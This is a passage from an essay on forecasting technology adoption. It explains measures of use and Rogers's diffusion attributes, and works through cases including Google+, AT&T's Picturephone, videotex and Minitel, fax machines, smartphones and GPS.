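# Forecasting technology adoption: how heavily promoted consumer technologies spread or failed

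## What counts as adoption, and what makes a technology spread

Adoption is the decision of a person, household or firm to start using a technology. Companies, investors and governments try to forecast how many people will adopt a technology and how soon, because plans for factories, networks and budgets depend on it. Much of the information about a new device comes from its sellers, who predict mass uptake for nearly everything they launch. Some of these predictions turn out to be right, so a forecaster cannot dismiss them all.

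Fortune (2008) collected sceptics' predictions about Apple's iPhone from the year before. One editor expected it to be a temporary novelty, and a Computerworld writer thought it might fail as Apple's Newton handheld computer had. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, saw "no chance" of it gaining significant market share. According to MacRumors' *Ballmer on iPhone Marketshare* (2007), he told USA Today that Apple might get 2 or 3 percent of the 1.3 billion phones sold, and that he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60 percent or more of them.

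Ballmer's prediction that the iPhone would not win a significant market share was too vague to score. According to Shortform's summary of *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the iPhone went on to hold 42 percent of the American smartphone market, which makes the prediction laughable, but only about 6 percent of the world market for all mobile phones. Ballmer conceded in 2009 that he had seriously underestimated the product, but he had never said which market he meant or what share would count as significant. Most claims about new technology are at least as vague.

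### Adoption, diffusion, penetration and ceiling

Much of the vocabulary comes from Everett Rogers, an American communication scholar who published the first edition of his standard work, *Diffusion of Innovations*, in 1962. In the preface to a later edition, Rogers (1983) described adoption in passing as "a decision to use and implement a new idea". His formal definition, which EBSCO quotes as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available", is stricter. A household that buys a bread machine and bakes two loaves has adopted it by the first definition but probably not by the second. For forecasting, the looser sense, a decision to start using, is easier to work with, as long as anyone who quotes a number also says what kind of use it measures.

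Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. The Open University's *Diffusion of innovations* points out that the population can consist of organisations as well as people. Adoption of the same product can look quite different in the two groups. Penetration is the share of a stated population that owns or uses the technology at a given date. If 250 of a town's 1,000 households have a dishwasher, penetration is 25 percent of households. The share of residents who live with one may be higher or lower, depending on the size of the households that bought one.

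Penetration plotted against time usually forms an S-shaped curve. The curve starts almost flat because few people know the product and fewer know anyone who owns it. It steepens as owners tell their friends about the product and shops begin to stock it, then flattens when few people are left without the product or those who are don't want it. The level at which the curve finally flattens is the ceiling. The Bass model describes this curve with an equation in which *m* is the ceiling.

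Rogers observed that many innovations take years to get from first availability to wide use, even when their advantages are obvious. Iowa farmers took more than a decade to switch to hybrid seed corn, and in the first years most adopters planted it on only part of their land.

An S-shaped adoption curve can level off far below 100 percent. A product can spread quickly through one group of enthusiasts, reach 5 percent of the population and stay there. At that point, its curve may look much the same as that of a product on its way to 90 percent, which makes forecasting difficult. Penetration can also fall when people stop using what they adopted. A running total of everyone who ever signed up doesn't reflect this decline, which is one reason to be wary of such totals.

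### Measures of use, from weakest to strongest

"Uses it" can mean almost anything between a passing acquaintance and dependence. Seven measures cover most of the figures that a forecaster will meet.

| Measure | Who counts | What the number can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Heard of it | Anyone who recognises the name | People with no interest in having it |
| Received it in a bundle | Anyone whose existing product now includes it | People who never noticed that it arrived |
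| Tried it once | Anyone who has ever used it | People who gave up the same day |
| Uses it weekly | Anyone with some use in a normal week | Very brief or accidental use |
| Uses it daily | Anyone with some use on a normal day | People whose employer requires it |
| Pays for it | Anyone who spends their own money on it | Forgotten subscriptions and devices in drawers |
| Would find it hard to give up | Anyone who says that losing it would cost them a good deal | People who would find a substitute within a week |

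The order is approximate, since many people pay every month for a gym they don't visit, and many depend on a free email service they use daily. Still, a number from high in the table is poor evidence for a claim about something lower down. Dearing (2023), who studies diffusion, describes individual adoption as a mostly ordered series of stages: awareness, persuasion, decision, implementation and sustained use. People drop out at every stage, so a count taken at awareness will nearly always exceed one taken at sustained use, often by a wide margin.

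### The case of Google+

Google opened its social network, Google+, in June 2011 to compete with Facebook, and tied it to products people already used, including Gmail and YouTube. Google (2012) reported in April of that year that more than 170 million people had "upgraded" to it. The Next Web's *Google's social efforts are paying off* (2012) reported 250 million accounts in June, 150 million of them active every month. By September Google was claiming 400 million upgraded accounts and 100 million monthly active users. Mangalindan (2012) thought the number of active users mattered more, since Facebook, with 955 million monthly users, didn't talk about registrations at all.

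Those monthly figures fall by 50 million active users over one summer, probably because the definition changed. MarTech's *Google+ Hits 400 Million Upgraded Accounts* reported that the company's September count included only people who visited the Google+ site or opened its mobile app.

That December Vic Gundotra, the executive in charge, called the service "the fastest-growing network thingy ever" in *Google+* (Gundotra, 2012). He reported that more than 500 million people had upgraded, 235 million were active somewhere across Google, and 135 million were active in the stream, the running feed of members' posts. The narrowest count was about 27 percent of the widest. Ten months later Gundotra (2013), in *Google+ Hangouts and Photos*, reported 540 million people active across Google each month and 300 million active in the stream.

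Neither figure required much activity. McGee explains in *Google+ Hits 300 Million Active Monthly "In-Stream" Users, 540 Million Across Google* that the 540 million included anyone with a Google account who commented on a YouTube video or clicked a "+1" button on an article. A Google spokesperson confirmed to MarTech, in the article *Google*, that even the seemingly stricter count of 300 million "in-stream" users included people who only opened the notifications bell on another Google page, such as Gmail, because that loaded the stream.

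MarTech's *Google+ Hits 135 Million “In Stream” Users* includes an argument from Google's side for the more generous count. Facebook counts people who use only its messenger or like button, so Google may count people who log in and use only Maps or Search, since it has profiles for them and can use those to serve them better. MarTech's writer disagreed and thought the in-stream figure was much closer to what Facebook reported. The point about Facebook's loose counting is fair, but the argument about Maps seems weaker, because a person looking up a street has not decided to use a social network.

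Figures for time spent on Google+ also conflicted. According to MarTech's *Google+ Users Spend 12 Minutes Per Day ‘In The Stream’*, Google said that active users spent 12 minutes a day in the stream, whereas outside reports earlier in 2012 had given a figure of three minutes a month. The averages may cover different groups, since Google's included only active users.

In *Project Strobe*, the October 2018 post announcing the closure of the consumer version of Google+, Google itself conceded that the service had "not achieved broad consumer or developer adoption" and disclosed that 90 percent of user sessions lasted less than five seconds. That percentage dates from five years after the 540 million figure, and it describes sessions, so a minority of devoted members could account for the other tenth. Google also had some reason to stress how little the service was used, because the same post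 revealed a software flaw that had potentially exposed data from up to 500,000 accounts. But other evidence points the same way. Bustle cites a 2015 study in which 90 percent of people with a Google+ profile had never posted anything, though reading without posting is use too.

The announced numbers could all have been true. By the bundle measure, Google+ had half a billion adopters within eighteen months, which would make it one of the fastest successes on record, but it failed when judged by the use that people chose and kept up. A forecaster who predicted "500 million users" in 2012 and one who predicted "a flop" could both have claimed to be right.

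### Rogers's five attributes

Rogers used five attributes, as adopters perceive them, to explain why people keep some products and ignore others that reach them just as easily.

Relative advantage is how much better a product seems to a buyer than what they already use. The advantage can be in money, convenience, satisfaction or social prestige. eLearning Industry's *The Diffusion Of Innovations* reports that researchers have found relative advantage to be the most important predictor of how fast an innovation spreads. A dishwasher has a large relative advantage for a family of five but a small one for somebody who lives alone and eats out.

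Compatibility is how well a technology fits the habits, values and equipment that people already have. An LED bulb that screws into an old lamp, for example, requires no change from its owner. Complexity is how hard the technology is to understand and use, and greater complexity slows adoption. Many households owned a video recorder for years without learning to set its timer. Trialability depends on how far a person must commit before finding out whether the product suits them. A streaming service can offer a free month, but a heat pump has to be installed before a household can try it. Observability is how easily other people can see the results. Neighbours notice a robot mower on the lawn but not insulation in the loft, however much it saves.

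Legal Evolution, drawing on Rogers's book, reports that these five attributes explain between 49 and 87 percent of the variation in the rate of adoption, and stresses that they are attributes as the target adopter perceives them. An engineer's test results matter only so far as buyers believe them and care. The percentages concern how fast innovations spread, not how many people eventually adopt them. They are also not a record of successful prediction, since explaining differences between innovations after people have made up their minds is easier than scoring a product before launch, when hardly anyone has a perception of it to report. Rogers himself listed the recall problem, people's trouble remembering when and why they adopted something, among the criticisms of his field.

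The attributes also don't simply add up. A product can be hard to learn and still spread if its advantage is large enough. Google+ looks like the opposite case. It was free to try, worked much like networks people already knew, and showed its notifications to anyone using Gmail. But it seems to have lacked an advantage over Facebook, where most people's friends already were, and its strengths on the other attributes could not make up for that.

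### Promotion, bundling, mandate and voluntary adoption

Adoption numbers can also rise for reasons that have little to do with how people judge the product. One is promotion, which is spending and publicity by sellers or governments to raise adoption. Users are still free to refuse, and sometimes do. Rogers opened his book with an example from the Peruvian village of Los Molinos, where the public health service tried to persuade people to boil their drinking water. After two years the campaign had largely failed, because boiling had low compatibility with the villagers' belief that boiled water was for the sick. Its advantage was enormous, but the villagers couldn't perceive it because they knew nothing of the link between water and disease.

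Bundling means adding a technology to a product that people already have, so that they receive it without choosing it. Until 2015, people needed a Google+ profile to upload a video, post a comment or create a channel on YouTube. YouTube (2015) announced that it would drop this requirement. Google's *Everything in its right place*, published at about the same time, acknowledged that users had said it made little sense for a Google+ profile to be their identity in all of Google's other products. While the rule lasted, part of the growth in Google+ profiles reflected demand for YouTube rather than for Google+.

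A mandate is a rule by an employer or government that people must use or supply a technology. An accountant whose firm requires her to file expenses in its new software every morning counts as a daily user, but her use is almost no evidence that she likes it. The firm itself may have chosen the software freely. Whether adoption was voluntary therefore depends on whose adoption is being measured, and surveys of firms and surveys of workers can differ sharply for this reason alone.

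Voluntary adoption is adoption by people who could refuse without losing much. It may still follow heavy promotion. Someone who buys a phone after seeing fifty advertisements for it has made a voluntary purchase. People can disagree about what counts as losing much. For example, a parent whose child's school sends notices only through an app can refuse the app, but would then miss the notices.

A forecaster has to predict different things for mandated, bundled and voluntary adoption. With a mandate, the main questions are whether the authority will issue the rule, enforce it and keep it. A bundle will reach roughly as many people as the host product does, so the forecaster mainly has to estimate what fraction of them will use the addition on purpose. Rogers's attributes are the main predictors only when adoption is voluntary. Mixing the three is risky because use that depends on a bundle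 or a mandate may end when the bundle or mandate does.

### What a claim must state before anyone can check it

To be checkable, an adoption claim needs a population, a measure, a starting date and a deadline. If the population is missing, the claimant can switch from smartphones in America to all phones on earth, as Ballmer's defenders may do. Without a measure, half a billion bundled profiles can be counted as half a billion users. The starting date determines whether time is counted from, say, the first prototype or the first sale. People most often omit the deadline. SuperSummary's *Superforecasting* summarizes Tetlock and Gardner's argument that forecasters tend to assume a timescale is implied, and that nobody can score a forecast without an explicit one.

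Words for likelihood are also ambiguous. Tetlock (2016) showed in *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* that people took "it might happen" to mean anything from 9 to 64 percent, and "a real possibility" anything from 22 to 89 percent. Ballmer's "no chance" was clear, since it means zero. A forecaster who wants a forecast scored, and not only judged right or wrong, should add a number.

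The rest of Ballmer's claim needs to be restated more precisely, using his own figure of 2 or 3 percent. "There's no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share" becomes "From the iPhone's release in June 2007 to the end of 2014, iPhones will not make up more than 3 percent of the mobile phones that people buy worldwide in any calendar year." This version specifies the population (everyone who buys a mobile phone), the measure (a purchase), and the start and end dates. The restated forecast is wrong, because the 6 percent share that Tetlock and Gardner cite is twice Ballmer's limit. It might well have been right if the deadline had been the end of 2008.

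## Collecting the failures: promoted technologies that were refused or came decades late

Forecasting how a heavily promoted product will do requires past products to compare it with. It is safer to choose these by what an observer could see at launch, such as the size of the campaign and the seller's predictions, before finding out what happened to them. Famous flops and famous hits are easier to find, but they can't show how often promoted products fail because they were selected by outcome.

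Suppose sellers heavily promote 100 new devices in a decade, and 20 reach a mass market. A researcher who studies only those 20 can learn how fast successful devices grow and how often their sales stall. She can't learn that a new device has a one-in-five chance of reaching a mass market, because the other 80 are missing from her data, a problem statisticians call survivorship bias.

Some published studies of product growth leave out failed products. In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis used sales records for 10 products in 19 countries to examine a pattern in which sales of a new product grow quickly, drop for years and then climb back to their old peak. On average, the drop began nine years after takeoff (the first sharp and lasting rise in sales), when 30 percent of the market already had the product, and it lasted eight years. At the lowest point, sales were down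 29 percent. Chandrasekaran and Tellis say that counting from takeoff lets them avoid products that "simply failed", which is reasonable for their question because a product that never took off can't slump afterwards. But the nine-year average applies only to products that took off, so a seller can't assume that a new product will have nine good years.

Definitions can also select cases by outcome. As Chandrasekaran and Tellis describe it, an earlier study by Goldenberg, Libai and Muller counts a slump as a saddle only if sales later pass the earlier peak. Every saddle ends in recovery by definition, so saddles can't be used to estimate how likely sales are to recover after a fall.

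The histories below don't fully follow the rule either. AT&T's Picturephone and the home information services known as videotex both had powerful backers and confident forecasts at launch, but people still write about them largely because they failed. They are good evidence of how promoted products fail, but not of how often they do. In *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, Wymbs and Schnaars (2004) call the videophone an extreme case, though they also hold that smooth, rapid growth is not the most likely outcome for a radically new product.

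### AT&T's Picturephone

AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, showed video calls to the public long before it could sell them. Uenuma (2020), in *The Long History of Video Chats*, dates the first demonstration to 1927. In 1964 the company exhibited the Picturephone at the New York World's Fair and opened public booths in New York, Washington and Chicago. Scientific American's *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket* (1964) quoted AT&T calling it "the first dialable visual telephone system with an acceptable picture". A three-minute call between booths cost $16 to $27 (about $166 to $280 in 2025 money), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Telephones Are Getting Back Into the Picture*. Callers also had to reserve a time. AT&T had closed the booths by 1968.

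Poor business at the booths doesn't seem to have lowered expectations. Gizmodo's *Face-to-Face Telephones on the Way (New York Times, 1968)* reproduces an interview in which AT&T's chairman, H. I. Romnes, expected "very considerable use within less than ten years". The following year Bell Labs, the company's research arm, devoted an issue of its magazine to the Picturephone. In *The Picture of the Future*, Julius Molnar, Bell Labs' executive vice president, predicted that it would displace existing means of communication before the turn of the century. He expected it to make many shopping and business trips unnecessary, and hoped it might even stop the growth of city traffic. His colleague Irwin Dorros thought large corporations would adopt it first and households would follow gradually.

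Neither Romnes nor Molnar gave a number that anyone could check. Later accounts give numbers but disagree on them. According to *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* in Invention & Technology, unnamed company officials forecast 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and 3 million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends reports that AT&T predicted 50,000 sets in 25 cities by 1975, but it also gives a million for 1980. The 3 million figure also appears in a 1969 study by the Institute for the Future for AT&T, which put 1985 revenue at $5 billion. The 3 million figure may therefore have started as a consultant's scenario rather than a sales target.

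The mayor of Pittsburgh made the first commercial Picturephone call on 30 June 1970, to the chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa. In an advertisement quoted in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020), AT&T said "Some people in Pittsburgh are seeing voices" and promised service in Washington and Chicago soon. The first set cost a company $150 to install and $160 a month, including thirty minutes of video calls. Each further minute cost 25 cents, and each additional set cost $50 a month.

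These prices reflected the equipment the service needed. An ordinary call used one pair of wires, while a Picturephone call used three, and the two extra pairs needed an equalizer, a device that corrects the signal, about every mile. The local exchange also needed a separate switch for the picture. Beyond six miles, equipment had to convert the signal to digital form. According to Invention & Technology, the picture took about 300 times the bandwidth of the voice. Subscribers got a black-and-white image about five inches square. Bell Labs claimed the image was as good as a typical home television's, though it had only about half as many lines.

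According to Historic Pittsburgh's *Mayor Flaherty and the Picturephone* (1970), which draws on AT&T's archives, eight companies had 38 sets between them at launch. A year later the city had only 33, according to Invention & Technology. The service spread to Chicago and its suburbs, and the number of customers peaked at 453 in early 1973. AT&T stopped marketing it nationally that year, and by the summer of 1974 Pittsburgh had five sets left. The peak of 453 customers was less than half of 1 percent of the 100,000 subscribers in the higher forecast for 1975 and less than 1 percent of the 50,000 in the lower one, so the service fell far short whichever forecast AT&T really made.

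Most sources say AT&T spent $500 million on the Picturephone. NYU Poly Archives' *The Videophone 2500* quotes the figure from a 1992 New York Times article by A. Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager, and Digital Trends calls it an estimate. The figure can't be traced to any published AT&T accounts. If it is roughly right, the company spent more than $1 million for each Picturephone customer it had at the peak.

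### Why people refused it, and why they later changed their minds

AT&T had tested the product before selling it. From February 1969 Westinghouse, the electrical manufacturer, had 41 sets in its offices in Pittsburgh and New York, and Bell Labs reported that users were enthusiastic. When the commercial service opened, Westinghouse was its largest customer, with 12 sets. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the trial linked two cities and the first commercial service covered only one. Still, people's enthusiasm for equipment on trial is weak evidence of how much of it their employer will rent.

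In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), Noll concluded that a picture added little to a telephone call and, for some users, detracted from it. He did not blame the technology or its cost. One summary of the paper says the public responded favourably to the invention but did not want to use it. *The PicturePhone*, from the NYU Poly Archives, reports an informal poll that Noll liked to take at his lectures. Some listeners raised their hands when he asked who would like to see the other person on the line, but very few wanted to be seen themselves, and a number would have paid extra to avoid it.

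A show of hands at a lecture is weak evidence, particularly when the lecturer has a view, but Molnar had noticed the same worry in 1969. He wrote that people trying the Picturephone for the first time were very concerned about how they would look on the other person's screen. He thought this would pass once the novelty wore off, and cited regular users at Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters, who were not typical customers. Noll believed that the company's market research was also too optimistic, because its researchers reported only the encouraging findings once senior management had committed to a product.

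Historic Pittsburgh attributes the sets' disappearance to high costs, but cheaper videophones also sold poorly for a long time. Mitsubishi offered a $400 model in 1988. AT&T tried again in 1992 with the VideoPhone 2500, which needed no special wiring and cost $1,500, later $1,000. It sold about 30,000, mostly outside the United States. British Telecom expected to sell 10,000 a year of a rival model from 1993, at £400 to £500 each, but sold very few. These failures favour Noll's explanation but don't prove it, because the cheaper machines also had much worse pictures. Mitsubishi's sent only still images, and the VideoPhone 2500 sometimes showed only one new frame every three seconds.

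Both explanations leave out how few people a subscriber could call. With 33 sets in Pittsburgh, each user could reach at most 32 others, all in the same city and some in the same building. AT&T had advertised the Picturephone as a substitute for travel, but at first it connected people who could easily have met in person.

Noll still saw no evidence of widespread demand in 1992. After 2000, Invention & Technology described video calls over the internet as at best a niche product, popular with homesick expatriates in Silicon Valley. Both judgements fitted the facts at the time. Then laptops and smartphones came with built-in cameras, so nearly everyone a person might want to see already had the equipment, and an extra call cost almost nothing. In 2020 Young described FaceTime, Skype and Zoom as easily accessible.

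That outcome counts against the strong form of Noll's argument. Many people did want to see each other on at least some calls when video was free and the other person could answer, but this doesn't show that they would have paid $160 a month in 1970. The best-supported explanation is that the Picturephone's advantage over an ordinary call was too small to justify its price when there was hardly anyone to call. These weaknesses reinforced each other, because the high price kept the number of subscribers low, which made the service less valuable to each of them.

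Deaf people who sign had much more to gain from a picture. In 2002 the US federal government authorised sponsored relay services, in which an interpreter translates between a signing caller and a hearing one. The next year the American company Sorenson released a videophone designed for deaf people, which used the customer's own television as its screen. It spread through schools for the deaf and then among deaf people generally. A forecaster who asked only what the average caller wanted would have missed this market.

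Molnar was wrong about the Picturephone, which disappeared long before the turn of the century. Video calls did eventually replace some trips, as he predicted, but so late that a company that built factories in 1970 to meet that demand would have gone out of business first.

### Videotex and the free Minitel

Videotex sent pages of text and simple graphics over a telephone line to a television set or small terminal. Users could send requests back to look up a timetable or check a bank balance from home. Its promoters in the early 1980s saw a large growth market. AT&T had already had a similar idea for the Picturephone, which could display information from a distant computer.

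The British Post Office opened its service, Prestel, in 1979. Subscribers paid a quarterly charge plus fees for their time online, some of the pages they read and some of the messages they sent. Prestel peaked at about 95,500 terminals. Even if each terminal had been in a different home, Prestel would have reached less than half of 1 percent of British households. British Telecom, which had taken over the service, closed it in 1994.

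AT&T launched a videotex terminal, the Sceptre, in the United States in October 1983. It had a wireless keyboard and a box that plugged into the television. Two newspaper companies used it for the country's largest videotex services, Knight Ridder's Viewtron in Florida and the Los Angeles Times's Gateway in Southern California. The Sceptre received about 120 characters a second, so a full screen of text took several seconds to arrive. Neither service reached a mass market.

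As with the Picturephone, people could admire videotex without wanting to buy it. According to *Anatomy of a failure*, consumers had little interest in buying AT&T's videotex equipment. Few strongly wanted to bank electronically or search databases in their spare time, and those who did had to buy a terminal before they could try the service. In Rogers's terms, videotex had a small relative advantage and poor trialability.

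France did better with the same technology. Its telephone administration opened a national service called Teletel in the early 1980s and gave subscribers the terminal, the Minitel, for free. *From Information to Communication* points out that everything Teletel used was readily available in the countries where videotex had failed. It attributes the better result to social inventions particular to the French system, and calls the suggestion that the French are simply different from everyone else "rather silly".

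The comparison rules out the explanation that the technology was too primitive for anyone to want. It doesn't show which of the French differences mattered most, because several occurred together. The state subsidised the system heavily as well as giving away the terminals, and users took enthusiastically to sending each other messages. Free terminals also attracted businesses to Teletel, since they could count on an audience that already had the equipment. As with Google+ profiles, though, the number of free terminals is weak evidence of adoption. The number of calls, or the money people spent on them, would be better.

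*From Information to Communication* also cites Prodigy, an American service owned by Sears and IBM, as confirmation that a home videotex market existed. That seems generous, because Prodigy's 900,000 subscribers in 1991 were only about 1 percent of American households. Prodigy does support the narrower point that the price of a special terminal was probably a serious obstacle elsewhere. Its customers used home computers they already owned, so, like Teletel's users, they didn't have to buy a terminal. Removing that obstacle didn't create mass demand on its own, though.

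The World Wide Web later offered most of what videotex had promised, including banking, shopping, timetables and news, though France kept its videotex system running until 2012. A British or American forecaster who said in 1983 that households would one day do these things on a screen was right, but anyone who invested in the Sceptre on that basis lost money.

### The fax machine and the computerphone

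The Picturephone faced competition from the fax machine. Noll recalled that AT&T's original market research had found business demand for visual telecommunications, but mostly for sending graphics. In 1969 Bell Labs engineers were working on a slower, sharper picture for drawings and reports, but fax machines eventually took over that job.

Fax machines also came late. In 1968 Xerox, Magnavox, Litton and other manufacturers were competing for a fax market that they expected to boom as the office copier had. Only about 4,000 machines were in use for business correspondence, but one executive predicted that sales would reach 500,000 within a few years. The machines were expensive and very slow, so companies kept using couriers. Prices fell and transmission became faster, and in 1987 manufacturers sold nearly 300,000 machines. If the executive meant annual sales, they were still well below his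 forecast nearly twenty years later.

Like the Picturephone, a fax machine could only reach people who had one too. But a fax arrived in minutes instead of the next day, and businesses bought the machines for that reason once they were cheap enough. The 1968 forecast was wrong mainly about when fax would become cheap and fast enough.

In 1984 several small firms launched the computerphone, a desk telephone combined with a personal computer. Most analysts expected fast growth, and forecasts put the market at $1 billion a year within a few years. Sellers promoted it as a way to save desk space. Less than a year later, one computer retailer who had failed to sell it said that people saw it as an expensive computer with a telephone attached and did not need it. A computer with a modem did the same work, and most offices already had a telephone.

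The computerphone's makers were selling a machine for a desk and had no plan for one that people could carry in their pockets. Smartphones now combine a telephone and a computer, but it would be a big stretch to say that the computerphone's makers were merely early.

### Refused, confined to a niche, or late

The table classifies each product separately from the activity it was meant to make common, because the two often had different fates.

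| Product | Uptake | The product | The activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picturephone, 1970 | 453 customers at its peak | Refused | Late: video calls became common decades afterwards |
| VideoPhone 2500, 1992 | About 30,000 sold | Refused | Late, as above |
| Videophones for deaf users, 2003 | Widespread among deaf users | Niche | Already established: signing |
| Prestel, 1979 | About 95,500 terminals at its peak | Niche | Late: people took it up on the web |
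| Sceptre terminal, 1983 | No mass market | Refused | Late, as above |
| Minitel, early 1980s | Wide use in France | Adopted with a free terminal | Early in France |
| Fax machine, 1968 | Nearly 300,000 sold in 1987 | Late | Late by almost twenty years |
| Computerphone, 1984 | Market never developed | Refused | Doubtful: the smartphone is a different product |

A sample of this kind should also include other heavily promoted launches, such as the Segway scooter, 3D television, virtual-reality headsets, Google Glass and the Humane AI Pin, a small voice assistant worn on clothing. The table leaves them out because classifying them requires forecasts and sales figures from the time, not just a reputation for failure. Companies still sell virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, so any verdict on those would also be provisional.

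A weak advantage over what people already had is the most common cause in the table. The Picturephone offered little over an ordinary call, and the computerphone offered little over a separate computer and telephone. The price of a special device made this worse for the Picturephone and the Sceptre, and it held back the fax machine even though the fax had a real advantage. Several products also lacked a complement, either other subscribers to call or services worth connecting to. These cases all come from telecommunications, where a product's value depends on other people having it, so they probably exaggerate how often a missing complement matters.

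Calling a product refused is also risky while there is still time for people to change their minds. The statistical model that Chandrasekaran and Tellis use for slumps in sales deals with a similar problem. It assumes that a proportion *c* of products will never recover. Among those that eventually will, a share *S*(*t*) are still waiting after *t* years. The chance that a product has not recovered by then is

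*c* + (1 − *c*) × *S*(*t*).

The same reasoning applies to an idea that has yet to find a market. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all such ideas never succeed and that 80 percent of the eventual successes take more than twenty years. The chance that an idea has not succeeded after twenty years is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90 percent. Twenty years without success therefore raise the chance that it never will from 50 percent to only 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56 percent. Someone who wrote off video calling in 1992, twenty-two years after the Pittsburgh launch, had less evidence than they probably thought. A real forecast would require estimating *c* from a sample that includes the products that never arrived.

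## Collecting the successes: how freely smartphones, GPS and others were adopted

A forecaster who compares a new device only with the Picturephone and the Sceptre will expect it to fail. Smartphones, GPS, microwave ovens and video recorders, by contrast, all ended up in most American homes or pockets. These cases are also selected by outcome, but a forecaster can still use them to test the common argument that a good technology spreads by itself, so one that its sellers have to push must lack value. People have made this argument about generative AI as well as about household gadgets. If it is right, the four successes should have needed little pushing.

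### Smartphones

The first smartphone on public sale was IBM's Simon, which reached American shops in August 1994. It weighed half a kilogram, cost $899 and had a touch screen for updating a calendar or writing a fax. According to *Simon says be smart* (Connelly, 2014), it had some loyal users and sold about 50,000 units, but left the market after six months. Its battery lasted an hour when used for calls. It also lacked online services to complement it, because the web was still new and phones had almost no access to it.

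The smartphone market was still small when Apple entered it. Low (2012), in *Are Smart Phones the Fastest Spreading Technology in Human History?*, reproduces figures that Michael DeGusta compiled for MIT Technology Review. DeGusta dates the real start of the American smartphone era to 2002, when pocket computers could first make calls. In the last quarter of 2006, Americans bought only 715,000 smartphones, 6 percent of all mobile phones sold. Until then, smartphones had spread not much faster than personal computers and more slowly than radio. They took about eight years to reach 10 percent penetration, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. smartphone adoption is faster than any other major technology shift*, which summarises the same data.

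Apple released the iPhone on 29 June 2007 and charged $599 for the 8-gigabyte model. Ten weeks later it cut the price to $399 and said it expected to sell its millionth iPhone by the end of September (Apple, 2007). It reached a million four days after the cut, on the 74th day of sales (Apple, 2007). The cut probably brought that date forward, but most of the first million buyers had probably paid the higher price.

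In 2008 Apple and AT&T, the only American network that carried the iPhone, changed how people paid for it. Apple (2008) announced a faster model, the iPhone 3G, from $199 with a two-year contract. AT&T (2008) planned to charge $599 without a contract, so the contract price included a subsidy of up to $400. Customers repaid much of that subsidy through their bills. Fortune's *The iPhone's new business model* (2008) points out that AT&T also raised the monthly data fee from $20 to $30, which added $240 over two years. As a result, the phone Apple sold as "half the price" cost $40 more in total than the original iPhone.

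Ralph de la Vega, who ran AT&T's mobile business, considered the subsidized $199 iPhone price necessary for mass-market adoption, according to Fierce Network's *AT&T will subsidize 3G iPhone*. When it announced the deal, AT&T (2008) warned investors that the new terms could lower its earnings by 10 to 12 cents a share in both 2008 and 2009. Fewer than 20 percent of its contract customers then had a device that combined voice, web and data, and iPhone customers were bringing in nearly twice the average monthly revenue.

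Apple also advertised. MacRumors' *Phil Schiller on History of the iPhone, Advertising, and Market Research* (2012) reports that Apple's marketing chief testified in court that the company's spending on American iPhone advertising grew from $97.5 million in fiscal 2008 to $173.3 million in fiscal 2010. BusinessTech's *Apple reveals rare ad-spend on iPad, iPhone* (2012) gives a total of about $647 million since the launch. In an internal document included in 9to5Mac's *Evidence presented by Samsung*, a member of Apple's sales team complained that makers of Android phones were spending "obscene" amounts on advertising, on the carriers that sold their phones, or on both.

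The complements that the Simon had lacked arrived in the same years. AT&T expected to have spent more than $20 billion on its wireless network between 2005 and the end of 2008. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 with more than 800 programs, at least 200 of them free, and announced the response in *iPhone App Store Downloads Top 10 Million in First Weekend* (2008). The App Store and the $199 price arrived in the same week, so sales figures can't separate their effects.

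By DeGusta's count, smartphones then went from 5 to 40 percent of the American population in about four years, a pace that only television had matched, in the early 1950s. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), 35 percent of American adults owned a smartphone in May 2011, 56 percent in May 2013 and 77 percent in November 2016. Ownership reached 91 percent in 2024 and has stayed there for three years, so it may be close to its American ceiling. Pew changed how it reaches people in 2023, so small differences between surveys from before and after the change are unreliable.

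Over time it became harder to live without a smartphone. Littlejohn and Morell (2024), in *The Soft Tyranny of Smartphones*, date the change to around 2017, the iPhone's tenth anniversary. Before then, they write, people could still function in society without one. Since then some car parks have accepted payment only by phone, some landlords have replaced door keys with an app, and many employers have required staff to confirm their identity with an app several times a day. Many banks also ask customers to approve payments in an app. During the pandemic Canada required returning travellers to show their vaccination status in an app called ArriveCAN. Littlejohn and Morell are arguing for laws against such requirements, so they collect the most striking examples and don't estimate how common they are.

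The dates matter more for a forecaster than the number of examples. If Littlejohn and Morell are right about 2017, 77 percent of American adults owned a smartphone before owning one became close to compulsory. Requirements can't explain that part of the growth, though some people surely got their first smartphone from an employer. Requirements may explain part of the later 14-point rise. Even in 2026, 21 percent of Americans aged 65 and over did not report owning one, so it is still possible to refuse, though with some difficulty.

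### GPS

The US Department of Defense built GPS so that its forces could find their position anywhere on earth. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* puts the cost of developing it at around $10 billion over two decades, but the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains that this often-quoted figure included planned spending up to 2002. By either account, taxpayers had covered the cost of the satellites before most civilians had heard of them. The signal was free to civilians, who only had to buy a receiver. The first handheld model for civilians, in 1989, cost about $3,000.

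The armed forces also deliberately distorted the free civilian signal, under a policy called Selective Availability, so that an enemy could not use it to aim weapons precisely. Jackson (2000), in *President orders elimination of 'fudge factor' in satellite positioning system*, reported that civilian equipment could fix a position only to within 100 yards. That was accurate enough for a hiker or a ship, but it could put a car on the wrong street. Carmakers had sold navigation systems since 1990, starting with Mazda in Japan, but these needed extra sensors and software to work out which road the car was on.

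President Clinton ended the distortion of civilian GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he promised civilians up to ten times more accuracy. By Jackson's figures, ordinary equipment became five times more accurate, improving from 100 yards to 20. The White House expected the change to encourage the use of GPS in cars. Its *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) counted more than 4 million users worldwide, fewer than one person in a thousand, and predicted that the market would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years. Over the following decade, drivers bought millions of portable navigation units from companies such as Garmin and TomTom, usually for several hundred dollars.

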